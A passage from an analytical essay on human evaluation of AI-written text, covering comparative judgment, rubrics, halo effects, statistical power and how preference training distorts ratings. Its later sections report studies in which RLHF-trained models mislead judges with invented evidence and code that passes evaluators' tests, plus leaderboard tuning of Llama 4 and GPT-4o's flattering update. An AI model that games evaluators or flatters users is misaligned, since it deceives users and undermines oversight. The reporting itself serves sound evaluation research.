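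Ratings and performance can also agree. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts in the original, in a version simplified by an AI model, or in both. Correct answers rose from 44.3% with the original to 48.2% with the simplified version. For biomedical articles, where scores started much lower, the gain was 14.6 points. People also rated the questions easier to answer with the simplified version, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but this rating is closer to an estimate of their own performance than to a preference for a text.

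*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that average ratings and average comprehension both rose, but the people who gave higher ratings did not understand more. Fifty people read three expert-written health summaries, then three that an AI model had tailored to questions they asked it. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83, and their ratings rose on all nine criteria. Practice may explain some of the gain, because everyone read the expert summaries first. Across individuals, no correlation between ratings and comprehension was above 0.08 in either direction. With 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, and Guo and colleagues did find one. In their data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a rise of about 0.04 to 0.05 in the normalized comprehension score.

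Ratings are therefore a reasonable way to screen versions of a text when a performance test would be too expensive, but they cannot replace the test when mistakes could have serious consequences. The test also needs careful design. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that with long texts, the test measured how well people searched for information instead of how well they understood it, and that many written answers were too short to assess. The questions must also match what the reader will use the text for. A multiple-choice test about a trial's methods would not show whether a patient knows to stop taking metformin.

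### Whose judgment counts

The result can depend on who judges when no performance test exists, as in fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words by AI models and by writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing. Each passage imitated a well-known author. Twenty-eight of these writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages without knowing which were by AI.

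When the models worked only from instructions and examples, general readers chose the AI passage as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Trained writers chose the human passage in 82.7% of cases, according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). Once the researchers had trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups favoured the AI passages, with an estimated 58% chance that trained writers would choose the AI passage for its writing and a 70% chance that general readers would. So the trained writers were not simply loyal to human writing, and a result from one kind of AI text may not hold for another.

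Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that the two groups gave different reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and ease of reading, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. The experts agreed moderately (kappa of 0.41 for writing quality when the models were given only instructions), and general readers hardly agreed (0.08). General readers' average preference for the AI passages is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular reader will like. The experts may have agreed more because their judgment was better, or because they came from similar programs and had written the human passages themselves, although nobody judged their own.

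Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes in emotion, and used them to train a separate model of each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to style, emotional shifts and the development of themes. This could explain why studies disagree about whether AI writes better stories than people. However, the non-experts and the experts mostly judged different datasets, so some of the difference may come from the stories or rating scales.

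Evaluators should choose whom to recruit based on the stated purpose. General readers are best placed to judge whether a holiday novel will please its buyers, while editors are better at judging whether a story meets a literary magazine's standards. Some texts need both kinds of judge. A doctor can check whether a summary for patients describes the treatment correctly, but only patients can show whether they understand it. Evaluators also shouldn't rely on people's own claims to expertise. Guo and colleagues excluded anyone with medical training, but some participants still called themselves experts on a summary's topic. Only 21% of this group answered all three questions correctly, the worst result of any group.

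## Choosing between overall preference, separate criteria and rubrics

After settling the length, the treatment of added facts, the reader and the use, an evaluator still has to decide what to ask the judges. Suppose the target is a Harbour Street briefing of up to 80 words that prepares a council member for questions about the burst main. Judges could give an overall preference ("Which briefing is better?") or compare two briefings on one named criterion ("Which gives the clearer account of the postponed replacement?"). They could also rate each briefing from 1 to 5 on several criteria, or score it with a *rubric*, a list, fixed in advance, of what earns or loses points. For example, a briefing might earn two points for mentioning the postponement and one for the $2 million, and lose two for each false statement.

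| Way of asking | Main cost | What it can miss | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Many pairs to judge when there are many systems | The reason a text won, and rare but serious errors | Choices flip when only length or style changes |
| Comparison on one criterion | A new round of comparisons for each criterion | Qualities that nobody named | Most answers are ties, or one text wins on every criterion |
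| Rating scale for each criterion | Training or examples, so that judges use the scale alike | Small differences between texts | Scores on unrelated criteria rise and fall together |
| Rubric | Expert time to write it and apply it | Qualities its author left out | Texts that experts can tell apart get the same points |

### The case for overall preference

Choosing the better of two briefings is easier than scoring each out of 5, because scoring requires a judge to keep a stable idea of what a 4 looks like across dozens of texts. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on such choices in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He intended it for judgments of quality as well as for physical quantities like weight.

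In the simplest version of the theory, a text's apparent quality varies a little each time someone judges it, and the judge picks whichever text seems better at that moment. If the average qualities of texts A and B are μ_A and μ_B, and σ is the standard deviation of the variation, then

probability that A wins = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ratings gives a curve of nearly the same shape.) Taking σ√2 as the unit, a text that wins 69% of the time is half a unit better than its opponent.

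Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the method lets us check whether the judgments are internally consistent. Suppose A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. A should then be one unit above C and beat it 84% of the time. If A wins only 55%, the judges were probably weighing different qualities in different pairs, and no single scale describes their choices.

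Education researchers later used comparisons to mark students' work. Alastair Pollitt's *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012) describes a version in which software chooses each new pair based on earlier results. Part of the argument for it is that the quality of an essay may not divide into a fixed set of parts. Experienced examiners can recognise persuasive force or depth of analysis but can't fully describe it beforehand, and a rubric limits them to what its author expected to find. For example, a press officer would immediately see the value of opening a briefing with the postponed replacement, because reporters will ask about it first, but the rubric above would give no extra credit for it.

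Research on machine translation gives this argument mixed support. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) reports that in a 2007 study, annotators took longer and agreed less when they scored translations than when they ranked them, so the field's main annual competition relied on rankings for years. In 2016 its organisers tried scores from 0 to 100 and found that these produced much the same ranking of systems. The scores also showed how good each translation was, which rankings can't do, so the organisers switched to them in 2017.

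Judges can make easy comparisons and still apply a stated criterion. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, held that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, which supports telling judges which attribute to compare. *RankME* (2018) combined relative judgments with a continuous scale and found that this made ratings more reliable while still giving separate results for each criterion.

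### Lawyers comparing and scoring legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, use both comparisons and rubrics. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Sixteen concerned transactions, such as preparing a checklist for a share purchase, and 14 concerned litigation, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, with between 2 and 26 criteria.

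To compare two methods of judging, a researcher needs a correct ranking that comes from neither of them. Yang and colleagues created one by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

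| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the intended better answer won | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Both differences are statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.494 to 1.021 for correlation and 0.067 to 0.186 for win rate.

With three levels, a task scores 1 if the levels are in the intended order and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and a random order scores 0 on average. The rubrics therefore did little better than a random order. But the 0.908 correlation makes individual lawyers look more accurate than they were, since a third of their choices went against the intended order. The correlation is high because it pools about 17 choices for each pair of levels in a task. If each choice independently has a 66.9% chance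 of being right, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. (This calculation is not in the paper, but it fits the results, in which pooled choices ordered a pair of levels correctly in 83% to 97% of tasks.) The 0.908 is therefore relevant to an evaluator who pools many judges' choices, while the 66.9% is relevant to one who relies on a single lawyer's choice.

More rubric scores would not necessarily have helped, because pooling them gives a more precise estimate of whatever the rubric rewards. When Yang and colleagues compared the points for single criteria, answers from different levels tied about three-quarters of the time. Even excellent answers got more points than intermediate ones in only 14.1% of cases, and fewer in 10.5%. Penalties did not cause this, since removing them changed little, and lawyers did not simply give every answer high marks.

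The rubrics may have had a narrower target than the prompts. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the 84 items concerned one of the six dimensions, but most of those were about completeness. A rubric can reliably check whether an answer contains the expected points but still measure nuance poorly. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

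It also gives little support to the idea that comparisons succeed by drawing on knowledge that experts cannot put into words. If that were the main reason, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience chose the intended better answer 55.7% of the time with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, while those with four to seven years did so 74.3% and 55.5% of the time. The groups are small, and senior lawyers may have had a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt. Still, the pattern fits the simpler explanation that choosing is easier than scoring.

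### Reversing the lengths

Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of the comparisons the longer answer was also the intended better one. The lawyers matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, so they clearly did not just pick the longer answer. A larger gap in length also did not make them significantly more likely to choose the intended better answer. But length could still have influenced many of their choices.

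To find out, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after Claude had replaced only the lower-level answer in each pair with a new one at the same level. The new answer was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the old one 600, the new one had about 1,400. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

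A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q), and assumes that the reversal changes only the sign of L:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%.

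The model predicts that the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time if the two answers were equally long. That is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different sets of judgments, and the lawyers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

Yang and colleagues conclude that comparisons recovered the intended order much better than these rubrics, and in less than half the time, but that this partly reflects the link between quality and length. They do not call the effect a bias, because longer legal work may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a new length may change more than its length. They consider comparisons promising for similar legal evaluations, but still see a use for rubrics where people need to know why an answer received its score. They also suggest that judges could consult a rubric while comparing answers.

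Their caution is right, because "excellent" in this study is only the standard that a prompt asked Claude to meet. A 1,400-word answer written to an "intermediate" standard may serve a client better than a 1,000-word "excellent" one. Without a stated length and reader, nobody can say whether the lawyers who preferred the longer answer were wrong. The study is good evidence that pooled comparisons detect a difference that these rubrics missed, but much weaker evidence that comparisons measure legal quality better. A word limit for all three levels would have made the evidence about legal quality stronger.

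The time saved also depends on the number of texts. Three answers make three pairs, so the lawyers had as many comparisons to make as they would have had answers to score. Six answers make 15 pairs, and at the median times, comparing them all would take about as long as scoring the six answers with the rubric (29 minutes and 28 minutes). Twelve answers make 66 pairs, which would take 127 minutes to compare, while scoring the twelve answers would take 57. Evaluators can avoid this increase by comparing only some pairs, but then they need a statistical model to combine the results.

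### Separate criteria and the halo effect

Asking judges about each criterion separately should show why one text beats another, but their general impression of a text can influence every rating, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. The same effect can occur with rubrics, particularly where an item leaves room for judgment.

Even asking annotators about specific errors doesn't fully prevent preference from influencing their judgments. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* examined whether assertive or complex wording affects how people mark individual errors. The concern comes from research on speech, where listeners judge a speaker's intelligence and honesty partly by style and tone. Similarly, annotators may be less inclined to mark a sentence as false if it sounds confident.

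High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo, because some qualities do go together. A muddled summary may be hard to read and missing important facts. An evaluator can test for a halo by planting a fault that affects only one criterion. In the 60-word Harbour Street summary, changing "$2 million" to "$20 million" makes the text less faithful to the article but no less fluent. If the average fidelity rating falls from 4.6 to 2.5 and the fluency rating stays at 4.5, judges are rating the two separately. If the fluency rating also falls, to 3.4, judges are letting the factual error affect how they rate fluency.

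One remedy is to collect ratings for each criterion in a separate task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that this made ratings on different criteria less correlated but cost more because evaluators had to run several tasks. Using different people for each task also stops judges from copying their rating on one criterion to the next. However, a judge asked only about fidelity may still be influenced by how well the text is written.

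An evaluator who scores criteria separately must decide how to combine the scores. Researchers often take a plain average, which gives a point of fluency the same weight as a point of accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that judges also state directly which text they prefer. Their answers can also show whether the list of criteria is incomplete. If one briefing wins on every criterion but loses overall, judges care about something the list leaves out. The evaluator must then decide whether it belongs in the target.

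### How a rating scale can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that averaging ratings from 1 to 5 can put two systems in the wrong order even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge's liking for a text is a number between 0 and 5, and the judge rounds it up to get a rating. Two systems each write two texts:

| | Liking | Average liking | Ratings | Average rating |
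|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2.9 and 3.9 | 3.40 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| System Y | 3.1 and 3.2 | 3.15 | 4 and 4 | 4.0 |

The judge likes X's texts more on average, but Y gets the higher rating because rounding adds 0.8 or 0.9 to each of Y's texts and only 0.1 to each of X's. The order reverses whenever the difference in average liking is smaller than the difference in what rounding adds. Rounding adds less than one point, so this can happen only when the systems are less than a point apart, but a new system is often only slightly better than the one before it.

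The example shows only that a reversal is possible. Over several hundred varied texts, rounding will usually add about half a point to both systems' averages. Two other assumptions probably cause more trouble. The first is that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a review in which 31 of 38 papers averaged ratings this way and only one gave a reason. The second is that judges use the scale in the same way. If one scores between 0 and 10 out of 100 and another between 90 and 100, the average depends heavily on who rated which text. Showing judges examples of the best and worst possible outputs would help, but nobody can say what those are for a story.

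A system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails badly. For example, a hospital should not use a system that writes the better discharge summary nine times out of ten but in the tenth wrongly tells the patient to keep taking metformin.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose asking judges to compare whole systems. A judge reads several texts from each system and estimates the chance, from 0% to 100%, that one is the better writer. They tested this with 90 people, who read stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers for five prompts each. The same people also rated the stories from 1 to 5. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to have no preference between human stories and the largest model's. The new question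 produced all five expected results, and the ratings produced two.

The ratings did less badly than that count suggests. They favoured the larger model in all three comparisons of size, although two of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison of human stories with the largest model's is more troubling, because the ratings significantly favoured the model while the estimates slightly favoured the human writers. The test also assumes that the expected results are correct. And a judge who reads five stories from each system may not see the rare bad failure that the method is supposed to take into account.

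### What ties reveal

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected both overall judgments and judgments on separate criteria. In their project, HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous AI models at once about a subject of their choice. After at least three exchanges, participants picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four criteria and overall.

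Only 10% of the overall judgments were ties, compared with 65% of the judgments on trust, ethics and safety. For communication style, the tie rate was between 17% and 20% in every age group. For task performance, it rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar in safety, or that ordinary conversations give people little to judge it by. The second explanation is plausible because someone who has chatted about football or a recipe has seen little of how either model handles dangerous requests. For such a criterion, Petrova and colleagues recommend conversations designed to raise the issue, which is better than discarding the criterion just because it produces ties.

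They also describe the overall judgment as a strong, decisive signal. The low tie rate shows that people could choose, but not what they based the choice on. If most people saw no difference in trustworthiness and a third saw none in performance, style may have settled many of the overall results. The separate criteria show where the models differ. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style, so a company that wants a research assistant should read its results differently from one that wants a friendly receptionist. The overall ranking also doesn't show differences between groups of people. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones.

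Judges who cannot declare a tie, like the lawyers in JudgmentBench, will give an answer whether or not they have a preference. Rating scales have the same problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rated a minimal greeting 10, 50 and 100. It distinguishes answers that reflect no preference from preferences that people construct on the spot, using whichever criteria come to mind. Showing some pairs to the same judge twice will expose the first kind, but not the second if the same criterion comes to mind both times. In that case, asking about a named criterion protects better than repeating pairs.

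### Whether tighter protocols create artificial agreement

Judges tend to agree more when a protocol defines the question more precisely. Critics can reply that this agreement is artificial because the protocol has removed the decisions on which people differ. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, studied judgments of automatically generated questions and found that annotators disagree for reasons that no instructions can eliminate. They warn that an unchecked effort to reduce disagreement could reward text that is less like natural human language. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, also questions whether evaluators should aim for the highest possible agreement.

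The objection is partly right about content units, since judges' high agreement on them doesn't extend to the choice of facts. JudgmentBench gives another reason to be cautious about agreement. Lawyers who scored the same answer with a rubric agreed moderately (0.442), yet their scores hardly recovered the intended order. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels chose the same level only 55.3% of the time, about the rate expected if each had a two-in-three chance of choosing the higher one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the lawyers who made comparisons mostly saw different answers. But the comparisons recovered the order better when pooled, even though agreement between the lawyers who made them was unimpressive.

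Sometimes, though, a narrow question is the right one, and agreement on it is real. Whether the Eastfield alert includes the Thursday deadline is a matter of fact, and a protocol that lets judges disagree about it is a bad one. But for a short story, a yes-or-no item such as "resolves the main conflict" might produce near-perfect agreement while hiding a useful dispute between two editors about whether the ending works.

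An evaluator can check how much disagreement a list hides by having three people each write one independently, then scoring the same texts with each list. If the ranking of systems stays the same, it matters little who writes the list. If the ranking changes, using a list has only replaced disagreement among judges with disagreement among list writers, and the evaluator should report the results for all three lists.

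Some disagreement also arises because one judge is stricter than another. If one judge rates three texts 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.55, although both put the texts in the same order with the same gaps. In *Agreement is overrated* (2019), Amidei and colleagues argue for using correlation to assess reliability, and here the correlation is 1. Correlation is the better measure when only the order of the texts matters. If a summary must score at least 4 to be sent to patients, strictness matters too, and alpha is more informative.

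Evaluators can use different methods for different parts of a target. For the hospital discharge note, a short rubric could reject any summary that misreports a change of medicine or omits the blood test. Doctors could then compare the remaining summaries on one criterion, such as how quickly they can find what to do next. A second group could give overall preferences and their reasons without seeing the rubric, which could reveal qualities nobody had thought to list.

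### How many examples an evaluation needs

Even with a good question, an evaluation can be inconclusive if the sample is too small. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a real one exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.80. Liu and colleagues estimated the power of comparisons between summarization systems based on content units. When two systems differed by one to two points in ROUGE-1 recall, 100 articles gave a power of only about 0.20. Using 500 articles raised it to about 0.50, so the study would still miss a real difference of that size about half the time. Recent human evaluations had typically used 50 to 100 examples, enough to reach 0.80 only when the systems were more than five points apart.

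The same problem affects preference judgments. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, with no ties and a different input for each comparison, the approximate numbers are:

| Share of comparisons the better system wins | Comparisons needed for a power of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 67% | 65 |

At the lawyers' median pace in JudgmentBench, 780 comparisons would take about 25 hours. If 65% of the answers were ties, as they were for trust and safety in HUMAINE, an evaluator would need more than 2,200 comparisons to get 780 without a tie. Adding judges for the same input makes the verdict on that input more reliable but doesn't show how the systems perform on other inputs, so it is usually better to spend a limited budget on more inputs.

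An evaluator who can evaluate only 100 examples should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and should not report a non-significant result as evidence that two systems are equally good. Statistical power is also not a reason to prefer one question over another. In the data from Liu and colleagues, ratings by workers who had not seen the article had more power than the protocols based on reference summaries, because workers' general preferences separated the systems more clearly than the content of the summaries did.

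## Evaluating models trained on human preferences

Evaluators can use general preferences to tell systems apart only if people like some systems' writing more than others'. Preference training widens those differences because it moves a model towards the kind of text people tend to choose. An evaluator who then collects overall ratings may find a statistically significant improvement in the ratings even though the model is no better at its task, or is worse.

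### How training changes what a rating measures

Developers train a reward model on which texts people chose, but not on why they chose them, so it gives higher rewards for both task-specific quality and *general appeal*, meaning how well a text suits people's general preferences. Training for higher rewards may mostly increase appeal, since sounding confident takes less skill than finding the most important fact in an article. The people who then evaluate the new outputs share many of the first group's tastes, so their ratings also reflect the increase in appeal.

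A rating can then be thought of as a weighted sum:

rating = a × task-specific quality + b × general appeal + noise

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and training raises a system's appeal by 1 point while its task quality falls by 0.4. The rating changes by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, so the system looks better although it does its task worse. (These numbers, and those in the next table, are illustrative.)

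Earlier checks of the ratings may not have revealed any problem. In this example, developers train systems L and M on preferences, M more heavily, and leave K alone:

| System | Quality before | Appeal before | Rating before | Quality after | Appeal after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.30 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.30 |
| L | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.15 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.45 |
| M | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.90 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.70 |

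Before training, the ratings ranked the systems correctly because the systems were almost equally appealing. After training, the ranking is exactly reversed, although the judges apply the same weights. It would also be reversed if training had left quality unchanged, since the ratings would then be 3.30, 3.65 and 3.90.

More generally, suppose the weights are equal, the noise has averaged out, and quality and appeal are unrelated across systems. If s_Q and s_A are the standard deviations of quality and appeal, then

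correlation between ratings and quality = s_Q / √(s_Q² + s_A²)

With s_Q = 1, the correlation is 0.97 when s_A is 0.25, but 0.45 when s_A is 2. If more appealing systems tend to be worse at the task, with a correlation of −0.5 between quality and appeal, the second figure drops to zero. Adding judges doesn't help, because it reduces noise but not the effect of appeal. A protocol that worked on older systems therefore needs checking again on preference-trained ones.

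### Errors that annotators don't notice

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how well overall scores reflect specific faults. They collected 900 texts, written by four language models or taken from human references: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

- harmful or offensive content
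- poor grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's limits, for example by giving opinions as if it were a person
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant content
- false statements
- misrepresenting information in the request (inconsistency, which is close to a failure of source fidelity)
- self-contradiction

A second group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, so the study can't show whether people would mind them.

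The low weight of false statements could mean that raters didn't care about them or didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations, because it relied on the errors the first group of crowdworkers found. If those crowdworkers missed many, the estimated weight would be too low.

A check with mismatched responses suggests that crowdworkers also had trouble judging each type of error separately. The researchers sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They rightly marked it as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, but they also marked more false statements and self-contradictions, although swapping responses can't create either. The researchers suspect what amounts to a halo effect. Some crowdworkers may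 instead have judged facts against the request, despite instructions to judge them independently of it.

The next experiment varied how confident the text sounded. Hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and the researchers marked errors in a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts marked, leaving out refusals:

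| Style | False statements, crowdworkers | False statements, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers marked false statements at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at only 9% of that rate in assertive texts. The researchers' figures are uncertain, because 300 texts across five styles leave about 60 for each, and the people marking them knew what the study was about. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the crowdworkers' figures were more than two-thirds lower for assertive texts than for cautious ones, and nothing in the researchers' marks suggests that assertive texts had fewer errors.

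If people miss errors in confident text, training on their preferences could teach models to sound confident. The study's evidence for this is preliminary. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, though a confident tone may be more justified in good answers. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models. Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning, sounded less assertive. The two models also differ in size, data and much else, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Still, Command's results suggest that a model can earn high scores without sounding as assertive.

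### Longer outputs and more convincing mistakes

Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go* with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They used three sources of preferences: people's choices between answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

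Outputs became longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 98% of the gain came from moving to longer outputs.

They also trained models with no learned reward at all, using only

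reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

which is highest when an output has exactly the target length. AI judges then compared each model's outputs with those of the original model:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after preference training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins after preference training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
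| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins for the longest of eight original outputs | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on preferences, but the judges did not simply prefer longer text. On WebGPT, the longest of eight outputs from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while outputs from the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed the text in other ways, perhaps by making it more descriptive. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty for moving too far from the original model helped, because it discouraged padding with repetition.

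Much of the added length was unnecessary, at least on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average output from 230 tokens to 128, and AI judges still preferred the shorter outputs to the longer ones 49% of the time. The same change reduced quality on the other two datasets. These win rates don't measure human approval, because they all come from AI judges, which may favor length more than people do.

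Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge outputs whose correctness was already known. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means preference training with a reward model.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run tests.

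For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained with two different reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other to people's judgments of similar arguments. Both training runs, and a third for programming, made people approve the outputs more often, while correctness barely changed:

| | Questions, Arena votes | Questions, task-specific judgments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
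| Wrong verdicts before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the models' task-specific training, people choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. One faulty program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, although that model's programs typically failed an evaluator's first test.

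Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The result therefore came from the reward that reflected human judgments rather than from further training alone.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people couldn't read in three minutes, so the evaluators were partly judging without the source. Real users are often in a hurry too, but a careful evaluation would allow more time. The programming result is less direct evidence about preferences, because that reward came from passing the two simplest tests, which Wen and colleagues used to imitate how people check code.

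Both studies used small models that are now several generations old, so we can't assume the effects are the same size in current models. Developers now also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, which may partly offset the tendency to make convincing mistakes. Preference training also doesn't guarantee high ratings. In the 2026 comparison of human and model summaries, carefully selected annotators preferred the human summaries to those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

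### Llama 4 and GPT-4o

In April 2025, two companies released models whose high approval turned out to be a poor guide to their quality. The first was Meta, which announced Llama 4 Maverick on April 5. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

Three days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a statement in which LMArena, as Arena was then called, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of its contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that the public version ranked 32nd and describes the experimental version's answers as longer, more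 heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

The experimental version dropped in rank when Arena added emoji and emotional tone to its style correction. In the votes Arena analysed, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though some of the positive answers may also have been better. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the two versions differed, so we can't tell from the gap in rank whether tuning for votes made the model less accurate. The gap does show that one version's leaderboard position may not apply to another with almost the same name.

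Choosing among many versions can raise a score even without tuning. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before the release, and that Arena let some companies publish only the results they wanted. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would on average score about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, that is a gain of 20 points from luck alone. (The calculation is illustrative, and assumes that the developer simply picks the highest score.)

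Access to voters' prompts can also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as fitting the leaderboard rather than improving in general, but a model that learns from real users' requests may also become more useful to those users. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Cohere's complaints about its treatment there led to the study.

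OpenAI's case is clearer because the company explained its decisions. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

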